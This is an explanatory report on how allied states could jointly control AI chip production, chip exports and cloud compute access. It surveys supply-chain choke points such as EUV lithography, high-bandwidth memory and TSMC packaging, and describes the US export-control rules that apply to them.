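# Multilateral controls on the AI compute supply chain: chip production, chip exports and access to cloud computing

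## Why would allied states control computing power together?

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors specialised for large parallel calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. The firms that can design these chips, manufacture them and equip the factories are in a few places, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Since October 2022 the United States has tightened its restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and persuaded some allies to restrict equipment too. Some researchers and legislators want a coalition of these states to go further and decide together who may make advanced chips, where the chips may go and who may rent time on them. Here, a coalition means any group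 of states that coordinate their rules on chips, chipmaking equipment or cloud access, with or without a treaty.

### What AI chips do, and why developers need so many

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and using one mostly involves multiplying and adding those numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while a GPU spreads them over thousands of small cores that work in parallel. During training, the chips run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the correct one, and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this process across trillions of words. After training comes inference, when the weights stay fixed and the chips use them to answer questions or carry out tasks.

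A rough calculation shows how many chips it takes to train a large AI model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of the preceding years, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, and chips in a large cluster might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one H100 would need about 40,000 years to train the model, and finishing in a hundred days would take roughly 145,000 of them. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 newer GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive has spoken of plans to bring 400,000 online next, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen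 Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but a single copy runs on only a few, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A company serving millions of users still needs a vast number of GPUs because it runs many copies at once. Limits on large quantities of chips therefore heavily constrain training and mass-market services but barely affect someone who already has the weights and a small server.

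### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

AI development needs compute, data and algorithms, and a government could in principle try to restrict any of them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for starting with compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone publishes them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A chip, however, can be in only one place, and while one user is using its full capacity, nobody else can use it. Whoever holds the chip can deny others access, if necessary by unplugging it.

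Chips are also easy to count, and their speed, memory and connections are easy to measure, so regulators can write rules with numerical thresholds. Large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and storage. Sites have since grown much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, which serves Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion.

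Another reason is that few firms make the goods involved. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, which states controlled to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The AI supply chain may be even more concentrated than the supply of nuclear goods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) counts one to three firms at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the goods that the main nuclear export-control group covers.

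The comparison also fails because the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls every year, while the amount of fissile material needed for a bomb does not change much. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 annually. Even at the bottom of that range, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years. Developers may also learn to split a training run across many small sites that attract no attention. Chip controls can hold back the systems that need the most compute at a given time, but a fixed limit becomes less effective at restricting any particular ability as time passes.

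### From a design to a rented machine

The path of one Nvidia GPU shows where governments might step in. Nvidia designs the circuits in California but has no chip factory. A foundry, usually Taiwan's TSMC, prints the design onto silicon wafers by lithography and cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin silicon layer of wiring, an advanced packaging method called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that the foundry makes the dies about 16 weeks before the chip ships and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet handle final assembly and testing, and the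 chips go into servers. According to Nvidia's annual report of February 2026, most of this supply chain is in Asia, and it is expanding in the United States and Latin America.

Most users of AI chips get access to them through cloud computing. A cloud company buys servers, installs them in a data centre and rents them out. Customers open an account, send programs and data over the internet, pay for the time they use and get the results back. They never handle the hardware and may be on another continent.

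A coalition can therefore control the production of chips, their location, and their use over a network. To control production, its members withhold machines, memory or foundry services from factories outside the coalition. This limits the future supply of chips but does not affect existing ones. To control location, they require an export licence (a government's permission to send listed goods abroad) for finished chips bound for certain countries, and they try to ensure that the chips stay where the seller said they would. Neither measure covers remote access, the use of a chip by someone who does not possess it. A company that cannot import GPUs can still rent them in a third country unless a rule forbids the provider to serve it. One advantage of restricting rentals is that a provider can end them at once, while exported chips are hard to recall.

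Compliance is hard to judge from any single fact. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) separates the questions of where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. Even when a chip is in the data centre named on its licence, a forbidden customer may be using it, or a legitimate customer may be using it for a forbidden job.

"Localising" compute in allied countries can mean two things. One is making the chips in coalition factories, which requires subsidies, engineers and years of construction. The other is installing them in coalition data centres, wherever they were made, which requires export rules, sites and electricity. OpenAI's cluster in Texas is local to the United States in the second sense, though Nvidia's chips are still made largely in Asia. A GPU made in Arizona and installed in a data centre in the Persian Gulf is local to the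 United States only in the first sense. The US framework for AI diffusion of January 2025 dealt with installation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that the framework sorted countries into three tiers and gave eighteen close allies preferential access. The government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

### What the controls are for

Supporters of joint controls have different goals, and these differences affect which controls make sense. Export controls have long had several aims. According to the National Academies, the US Export Control Act of 1949 listed its objectives as relieving domestic shortages, supporting foreign policy and controlling items critical to national security.

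Most US policy so far has aimed at denial, which means keeping a particular rival's stock of compute small relative to one's own. AI systems increasingly matter to military and cyber operations. *Beyond Chips*, an analysis from the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, observes that China has ample data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people, which leaves compute as one of the few scarce inputs that outsiders can withhold. A government pursuing denial has reason to restrict the rival's access to chipmaking equipment, finished chips and rented compute, but not to limit anyone at home.

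Others care first about supply for domestic users. Shortages of memory, packaging or processor dies affect who gets compute and at what price, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that a conflict over Taiwan could cut off production, so they want chip factories at home. Giving domestic buyers priority and subsidizing factories both serve this aim, but they can also cause conflict between allies, since an ally's companies are foreign buyers too.

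One reason to control computing power together is to prevent misuse by terrorists and small hostile states, which could use AI to build biological weapons or attack power grids. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states track the location of high-end chips and stop smuggling, as they do with nuclear material. A rival great power may cooperate on this because it has the same enemies. But a group that needs only one copy of a model needs few chips, so checking cloud customers and protecting model weights probably matter more for this purpose than how many chips are exported.

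Finally, some authors see chips as a way to enforce safety rules, or to slow AI development if governments come to think it too dangerous. Belfield proposes making access to chips conditional on accepting oversight. A state without a certified system for regulating frontier AI could not import advanced chips, and a company that refused regulation could not accumulate them. Barnett describes a stricter regime in which states prohibit training above a set amount of compute, gather all large clusters into monitored data centres and let other states verify compliance. Barnett argues that much the same arrangements would serve governments that only wanted to slow or steer development.

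These last proposals are in tension with denying chips to rivals. A rule about dangerous training has to apply both at home and to rivals, who must agree to inspection. Denial gives a rival little reason to agree and a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If the rival succeeds, there will be more factories to monitor, some of them outside the coalition's reach, and Barnett warns that a less concentrated supply chain would make new chips substantially harder to track. People who want to win an AI race and people who want to be able to stop it may therefore support the same export ban this year but disagree about almost everything that should follow.

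### Why one country acting alone fails

Suppose countries A and B make equally good AI chips, and country T buys 100,000 a year, 60,000 from A and 40,000 from B. If A bans sales to T and B's factories have room, B sells T the missing 60,000. T then has as many chips as before, and B has gained the sales A lost, along with money to design its next chip. T goes without those chips only if B also refuses to sell them.

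A's ban may fail even when every factory is already full. B can send T chips that it used to sell to other customers, and those customers can buy the chips that A no longer sells to T. T still gets its order as long as B makes at least 100,000 chips in total and T is willing to pay.

The example also shows why a joint ban is fragile. B gives up 40,000 sales a year while both countries comply, but it could make all 100,000 if it quietly dropped out. The more faithfully A complies, the more B stands to gain by leaving. A has the same incentive to leave, so B will want some assurance that A is complying.

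After the Second World War, the United States recognised that controls against the Soviet bloc would not work if other countries freely sold the same goods, according to International Business-Government Counsellors, a consultancy. It negotiated joint controls with its allies, and a 1951 law threatened to cut off aid to countries that did not cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* similarly warns that controlling a product available from foreign sources may both fail and put US firms at a disadvantage. American Action Forum finds that the present controls follow this pattern, since US rules have historically been stricter than those of Europe and Asia and foreign companies are making sales that US firms cannot.

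The case of two identical suppliers is a simplification, because countries along much of the chip supply chain sell different things, and a finished chip needs all of them. If A alone makes a machine that every advanced factory must have, A can stop T's factories without B's cooperation. The number of states that have to join therefore depends on which stage is controlled. Every country with a workable substitute at that stage must take part, but controlling one stage may be enough to stop the stages that follow.

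The United States does not control enough stages of the compute supply chain by itself. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States cannot slow China substantially without the allies that produce memory chips and chipmaking equipment, and names Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands among the countries in the supply chain. However, the United States claims legal authority over some foreign-made goods that use American technology under its foreign direct product rule, and can use this authority to press hesitant allies.

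Controls on renting computing power need the widest agreement, because a data centre can operate in any country that has electricity and can buy chips. A customer turned away by providers in one country can try those in another. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more generally that unilateral rules leave gaps between jurisdictions, where circumvention tends to happen. Chip-exporting states have some leverage over the countries that host data centres, because the data centres need chips and an exporting government can make rules about customers a condition of the export licence.

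## Where are the choke points in the chip supply chain?

Making an AI chip involves hundreds of steps and thousands of suppliers, but a coalition could stop production at only a few of those steps. A choke point is a step whose suppliers are so few and so slow to replace that their refusal to supply stops the later steps. A monopoly is a choke point only if it would be slow to replace. If one company makes every machine of some type but a rival could copy the machine within a year, refusing to sell it delays the buyer by a year and creates a competitor.

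How useful a stage of the supply chain is as a choke point depends on how many suppliers there are and in how many countries, how many years a newcomer would need to match them, whether older technology can do the same job at an acceptable cost, and whether governments can observe the trade. A machine that arrives in dozens of crates with its own installation crew is easier to track than a bottle of chemicals or a software file.

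Choke points also differ from bottlenecks. A bottleneck is whichever input is scarcest at the moment, and it can disappear once suppliers build more capacity. A choke point can exist even without a shortage, because it depends on how long a buyer would need to recover after losing its supplier.

### Design software

Engineers at Nvidia or Google describe what a chip should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors and wires. The software also simulates the circuit, checks that signals arrive on time and tests the layout against the chosen foundry's manufacturing rules. Most of the advanced tools come from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which is based in the United States but German-owned.

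A rival would need years to match the leading suppliers of chip design software, partly because those suppliers work with foundries to prepare the software for each new manufacturing process. US controls already cover software for designing gate-all-around transistors, the type used in the newest chips. But old versions still work for old processes, and unlicensed copies can cross borders without passing through customs. Withholding updates is therefore a much greater obstacle to a company moving to a new process than to one that wants to keep making its current products.

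### Lithography

A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer, it deposits a film on the wafer, coats the film with a light-sensitive material called photoresist, projects a pattern onto it and etches away what the pattern does not protect. The full process can take up to six months, according to the *Strategic report* for 2025 from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography. Lithography is the step that prints the pattern, so it determines how small the transistors can be.

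The smallest feature a machine can print follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the size of the feature, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) describes how widely the optics gather and focus it. The factor k₁ depends on the rest of the process, and 0.3 is a realistic value for demanding work. Immersion DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to about 1.35, so they can print features of about 43 nanometres in one exposure. EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33 and can print features of about 12 nanometres. ASML's newest EUV machines have an NA of 0.55, which reduces the feature size to about 7 nanometres, and the company expects them to start supporting high-volume production in 2027.

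EUV light is very hard to produce and direct. Inside the machine, a laser vaporises tens of thousands of tin droplets a second, creating a hot plasma that emits the light. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany makes the mirrors and is ASML's only supplier of optics for both EUV and DUV machines. Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can build, and ASML warns investors that it would effectively be unable to do business if Zeiss stopped supplying it for a prolonged period.

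ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines, and ten years is a reasonable guess for how long a rival starting from little would need to build its own. ASML introduced its current EUV platform in 2013, after many years of research, and shipped the first system for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. The 0.55 NA version took almost another ten years. A newcomer would also have to replace Zeiss and many other specialised suppliers, although one with experienced engineers and existing machines to study might be faster. The trade is also easy to observe because so few machines are sold. ASML's *Financial performance* records sales of 48 EUV systems and 279 DUV systems in 2025.

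Older immersion machines can partly replace EUV through multiple patterning. For example, a layer may need one line every 43 nanometres, but an immersion machine can print lines only every 86 nanometres, because the narrowest line and gap it can print are 43 nanometres each. The factory therefore prints every second line, narrows the lines by etching, and then uses another mask, shifted by 43 nanometres, to print the lines in between. Repeating the process can make the pattern even finer.

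Each extra exposure takes machine time, another mask and more rounds of deposition and etching. It also adds a chance of misalignment, which lowers yield, the share of chips that work, because a line slightly out of place can ruin the whole chip. Suppose a design has 20 critical layers and each exposure leaves 99.5% of chips undamaged. With one EUV exposure per layer, about 90% of chips survive. With four DUV exposures per layer, the factory needs 80 exposures instead of 20, and only about 67% survive. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a factory can make advanced chips without EUV and still struggle to make them cheaply or in large numbers.

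This makes immersion DUV a choke point too. ASML makes most of these machines and Japan's Nikon makes the rest. Even factories with EUV need DUV, because it prints most of a chip's layers. In 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to ban sales of the most advanced immersion models to China and to require licences for older ones. According to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, the Netherlands did not extend its controls to the older models until September 2024. Chinese firms stockpiled them in the meantime and used them for multiple patterning. A licence requirement is also weaker than a ban, and *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that allied firms can still sell Chinese buyers older lithography machines capable of making AI chips.

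### Etching, deposition and inspection

Etching tools remove material with reactive gases, and deposition tools add films that may be only a few atoms thick. Inspection tools look for defects and check that each layer lines up with the one below. Without them, a factory may learn of a fault only when it tests the finished wafer. ASML estimates that its newest electron-beam inspection system can reveal problems up to a month and a half earlier than those final tests, which matters to a factory trying to raise its yield.

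Five companies lead the overall chipmaking equipment market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML. American Action Forum cites industry figures showing that the United States accounted for 41% of the value added in chipmaking equipment in 2024, and Europe and Japan for 24% each. KLA specialises in inspection. Applied Materials and Lam compete with Tokyo Electron in etching and deposition, so their customers would switch to Tokyo Electron if the United States banned those tools without Japanese support.

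Chinese toolmakers are a further problem for such a ban. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level that advanced production requires. The tools may process fewer wafers per hour, and Chinese firms would struggle to build enough of them quickly. Even so, a coalition that withheld its own etching and deposition tools might gain a few years at most. ChinaTalk does not see a comparable Chinese substitute in lithography.

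### Materials, masks and wafers

Japan is particularly strong in the materials that chip factories use up. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu are among the main makers of advanced photoresist. Shin-Etsu and Sumco lead in silicon wafers, with competitors in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea. Hoya and AGC make the blank plates for EUV masks, which carry the pattern that a lithography machine prints onto the wafer. These products are hard to copy because tiny impurities reduce yield, and a factory may spend months testing a new material before adopting it.

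Photoresist spoils within months, so buyers cannot build up years of supply. Cutting it off could therefore hurt a working factory much sooner than a ban on new machines. But a cutoff would be hard to enforce, because the quantities are small, intermediaries can resell the chemicals, and customs officers cannot easily tell an advanced chemical from an ordinary one. Just Security identifies photoresists, specialty gases and advanced substrates as a significant gap in US controls. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that SMIC, China's largest foundry, and the memory maker CXMT were still receiving large volumes of single-source foreign chemicals and materials.

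Substrates are the layered boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the server. The Japanese company Ajinomoto supplies most of the main insulating film inside them, ABF. Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* (2026), a blog post, describes supply as tight enough for AI and memory customers to sign multi-year contracts. This is weak evidence for a choke point, but it suggests that substrates deserve more attention than they usually get.

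### Foundries

TSMC dominates the manufacture of advanced processor dies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-component data puts TSMC's share of worldwide capacity for the 5-nanometre generation and below at about 90%, with a range of 85% to 95%. Samsung and Intel have most of the experience outside TSMC. A rival cannot match TSMC just by buying the same machines, because a foundry raises its yield by finding and correcting thousands of small problems over years of production. A rival without EUV also has the costs of multiple patterning.

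AI chips take up little of this capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic output in 2025, and that Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre-family wafers than all four combined. If AI companies need more dies, they can outbid phone makers for capacity, at least for a while.

A foundry knows which company placed an order but may not know who will end up with the chips. The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies for its Ascend AI chips from TSMC despite the export controls. A government in the coalition can inspect TSMC's factories, but it also needs TSMC to investigate its own customers.

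### High-bandwidth memory

The largest AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because ordinary memory modules cannot supply data fast enough. An HBM stack has thousands of tiny vertical connections running through its silicon. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the advanced types in large volumes. SK Hynix, citing Counterpoint Research, says it had 62% of HBM shipments in the second quarter of 2025 and 57% of HBM revenue in the third.

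Leadership can shift quickly among these firms. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that Samsung was the first to complete validation of HBM4, the latest generation, while interface problems delayed SK Hynix's mass production to the third quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) found that SK Hynix still led total supply in August, but Samsung was growing quickly. Both firms are in South Korea, which matters more to a coalition than the competition between them. Without South Korea's consent, a ban on HBM would depend on US claims of authority over Korean products.

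HBM production is also hard to expand. An analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware estimates that a gigabyte of HBM takes three or four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of DDR5, the ordinary memory in new computers. Memory makers have to make less of other products to make more HBM. Epoch AI calculates that HBM's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

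US restrictions on sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's production and expects that the company will not catch up with Nvidia by 2030, even as China's domestic manufacturing grows. Older HBM can partly substitute for newer versions, but a chip with slower memory spends more time waiting for data.

### Advanced packaging

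Almost all high-end AI chips use TSMC's CoWoS packaging process, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between processor and memory. TSMC therefore dominates both the fabrication and packaging of these chips, and even dies made in its new American factories may have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

However, packaging capacity has grown too fast for packaging to be a durable choke point. CoWoS capacity was 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) reports an estimate of 130,000 for the end of 2026 and a plan for 260,000 by 2028. Equipment for new lines takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, 2026). Intel offers a rival method, EMIB, and chip designers are also looking to packaging firms such as Amkor.

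A newcomer would not immediately match TSMC's quality. TrendForce (2026) reports yields above 98% for the largest packages TSMC now makes in volume, and a failed package wastes expensive memory as well as the processor. But the speed of expansion suggests that a well-funded rival with access to equipment could build a usable alternative in a few years.

### How the stages compare

The replacement times in the table are rough estimates of how long a rival outside the coalition would take to replace the present suppliers if it could no longer buy from them. They are based on how long today's leaders took to develop their technology and how close substitutes already are, so the order of the stages is more reliable than the number of years. The last column describes controls on sales to China.

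| Stage | Main suppliers | Country | Latest market share | Estimated time to replace | Do controls cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany | Three firms supply most advanced tools | 5 years or more for the newest processes | Partly: tools for the newest transistors |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands, with German optics | 100% | About 10 years | Yes |
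| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan | ASML makes most machines | 5 to 10 years at high volume | Partly: advanced models banned, older ones need licences |
| Etching, deposition, inspection | Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | All chipmaking equipment, 2024: US 41%, Europe 24%, Japan 24% of value added | 2 to 5 years for etching and deposition, probably longer for inspection | Partly: advanced tools |
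| Photoresist, mask blanks, wafers | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Sumco, Hoya | Mainly Japan | Japanese firms lead in all three | 3 to 10 years, depending on the material | Largely not |
| Leading-edge foundry | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | TSMC about 90% | 5 years with coalition tools, longer without | Yes, for advanced AI chips |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | SK Hynix 57% of revenue, third quarter of 2025 | Past 2030 at comparable volume | Yes, since December 2024 |
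| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Intel, Amkor | Taiwan, United States | TSMC packages nearly all high-end AI chips | 2 to 4 years | Mainly through controls on the finished chip |

EUV lithography is the strongest choke point by every measure except substitution, since multiple patterning is a costly alternative. HBM is nearly as strong, but it is small, easy to store and made by competing firms. Packaging has caused some of the worst shortages, but it is probably one of the easier stages for a determined rival to rebuild.

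### Servicing, spare parts and subcomponents

A country that bought hundreds of lithography machines before a ban on new ones can go on making chips with them for decades if it can maintain them. ASML estimates that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

Chipmaking tools need constant servicing. ChinaTalk describes how ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate tools, carry out preventive maintenance and swap parts. Service and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. Upgrades can make an installed machine process more wafers per hour, so selling them to a factory is partly equivalent to selling it another machine.

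US rules prohibit American toolmakers from servicing advanced Chinese factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies do so. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would press both countries to ban it too. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the tools would be inoperable within a year without support. ChinaTalk is more doubtful because many of the engineers who maintain the machines in China are Chinese, and factories could hire them at higher pay if the Dutch toolmaker ASML withdrew.

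Spare parts would be harder to replace than engineers. A DUV machine regularly needs new laser components, which come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton in Japan. A ban on ASML's servicing might not stop those firms from delivering parts directly, unless it named them too. Beijing RSLaser might supply a domestic alternative, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many parts. A complete halt would therefore probably take more than a year, although machines would break down more often and yields would fall.

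Controls also need to cover the parts inside new machines. If a coalition controlled finished lithography systems but not mirrors, lasers or precision stages, a rival could buy the components that are hardest to make and build the rest itself. Germany belongs in any coalition on lithography because Zeiss makes the mirrors for EUV machines, even though no German company sells the machines themselves. The United States has leverage over ASML because ASML has factories there and uses American technology.

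### Which input limits the number of chips?

A packaged AI chip needs processor dies, memory and packaging capacity in fixed proportions, so the scarcest of the three limits output. Nvidia's B300, for example, contains two large processor dies and 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Suppose the whole industry had made only B300s in the fourth quarter of 2025, with access to the world's supply of each input as Epoch AI estimates it.

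Epoch AI puts the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in that quarter at $11.2 billion. At an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, the memory for one B300 costs $4,320, so the supply is enough for about 2.6 million B300s.

TSMC's packaging capacity was about 66,000 wafers a month, or nearly 200,000 in the quarter. About 16 packages of this size fit on one wafer, based on the dimensions of the dies and memory, so that capacity was enough for about 3.2 million chips.

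The B300's processor dies are made on wafers of the 5-nanometre family, of which the world produced about 640,000. Each wafer fits roughly 60 dies of 800 square millimetres. If two-thirds of them work, a wafer provides 40 good dies, enough for 20 chips at two per chip, and all the wafers together would be enough for 12.8 million chips.

| Input | Supply, fourth quarter of 2025 | Amount per B300 | Chips possible |
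|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $11.2 billion | $4,320 | 2.6 million |
| Packaging | 200,000 wafers | 1/16 of a wafer | 3.2 million |
| Processor dies | 640,000 wafers | 1/20 of a wafer | 12.8 million |

Memory is the limit, and about a fifth of the packaging capacity would go unused. The calculation leaves out losses during packaging, which lower all three totals by the same proportion. But the gap between memory and packaging is sensitive to the price of HBM. At $12 per gigabyte, there would be enough memory for 3.2 million chips, the same number as for packaging.

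Epoch AI's estimates of actual use, which cover more than one chip model, also suggest that HBM was the tighter constraint that quarter. The four large US designers used 97% of the world's HBM and 84% of its CoWoS capacity. To make 10% more chips with the same mix of products, they would have needed 107% of the HBM supply but only 92% of the packaging capacity. In late 2024, by contrast, they used 98% of the packaging capacity and less than 70% of the HBM.

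The choke points have changed again in 2026. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites TrendForce's forecast that the packaging shortfall would narrow from about 20% early in the year to 10% by its end, leaving memory as the tighter limit. But TSMC still called packaging "extremely tight" in July, according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes were also in short supply by September. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use the 3-nanometre process, where they compete directly with phone processors for capacity.

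Packages are also getting larger, so chip output grows more slowly than the number of wafers. DQIndia's *TSMC and advanced packaging surge fueled by NVIDIA* gives a forecast of 7.4 million Nvidia GPUs from 678,000 packaging wafers in 2026, or about 11 per wafer. At that ratio, 130,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 1.4 million GPUs a month, if the memory and dies were available.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) concluded that memory had become Huawei's bottleneck, and estimates of China's HBM stockpile are consistent with this. *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* (Design & Reuse), citing SemiAnalysis, puts the stockpile at about 11.4 million stacks from Samsung. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses one processor die and four stacks, and the 910C uses two dies and eight stacks. Huawei's 2.9 million dies from TSMC would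 need 11.6 million stacks, which is close to the whole stockpile, so any additional dies from Chinese foundries would need memory from another source.

Bottlenecks also affect how much chip exports reduce domestic supply. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that the US policy on licences for Nvidia's H200 requires evidence that sales to China will not reduce the capacity available to US customers. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, so two of them use about as much memory as one B300. When memory is the limit, making a million H200s for export could mean making half a million fewer B300s for domestic customers. When packaging or dies are the limit, the ratio is different, and regulators would have to recalculate it.

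### Controlling machines or controlling chips

Controls on finished chips work almost immediately. When the United States restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025, Epoch AI estimates that the company was left with 600,000 to 700,000 units in stock. Controls on components take a little longer to work because buyers can draw on stockpiles. Epoch AI cites an estimate that Samsung sent about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, just before the US restrictions took effect. In the following quarter, the share of world HBM supply going to buyers other than the four large US designers fell from 36% to 15%.

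Controls on equipment may take years to have much effect, because factories keep using the machines they have and a ban on newer machines matters only once the buyer would have used them. The first Trump administration began working with the Netherlands to block EUV sales to China in 2018, when EUV was just entering mass production. The lack of EUV has hurt Chinese chipmakers more since then, as more chip designs have come to depend on it.

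Chipmaking machines are much harder to divert than chips. ASML sold 48 EUV systems in 2025, each of which needs a purpose-built factory and regular support from the manufacturer. Nvidia sells millions of GPUs a year, and a smuggler can carry several in a suitcase. But a smuggled GPU wears out or becomes obsolete within several years, as CNAS points out, while a lithography machine that evades the controls can produce chips for decades. The older DUV machines that China bought before the Dutch rules changed may well matter more than many shipments of smuggled GPUs.

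Equipment controls can also reinforce controls further along the chain. For example, a ban on HBM sales stays effective longer if the buyer cannot get the tools to make its own. TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM Market Forecast* (2026) finds that equipment restrictions are holding back Chinese memory makers' expansion.

A coalition that controls only chips or only chipmaking machines leaves a rival an obvious way around the controls. If it withholds the machines but sells chips freely, the rival can import the computing power it needs while its own toolmakers catch up. If it withholds chips but sells the machines, the rival's chipmakers can use them to supply a home market without foreign competition.

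## Which laws let allied governments control chip exports?

A coalition can withhold chips, memory or chipmaking equipment only if its governments have the legal power to stop private companies from selling them. The United States has the widest powers, including some over goods that foreign companies make abroad. Its allies can also restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, but they have fewer ways to do so, and most cannot easily single out one country or company.

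### How an export control works

Export controls apply mainly to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over these goods. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules and decides who gets a licence.

The basic tool is a control list, which describes goods, software and technology by their technical properties. Anyone sending a listed item to a restricted destination must apply for a licence. For AI chips, the main US measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000, above the threshold of 4,800 that BIS set in October 2023.

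Companies can design products to fall just below a numerical limit. The first US limits on AI chips, from October 2022, covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections and sold those instead. BIS found that these chips were almost as good as the originals for training AI models, and in October 2023 it dropped connection speed from the test.

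The strictness of a licence requirement depends on how readily officials grant licences. In *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Allen and Goldston (2025) note that US officials generally presumed they would refuse applications to sell controlled chips to China. In practice this was a ban. Japan's 2023 rules on chipmaking equipment reportedly carried no such presumption. The United States has since relaxed its policy for some chips and now considers sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case.

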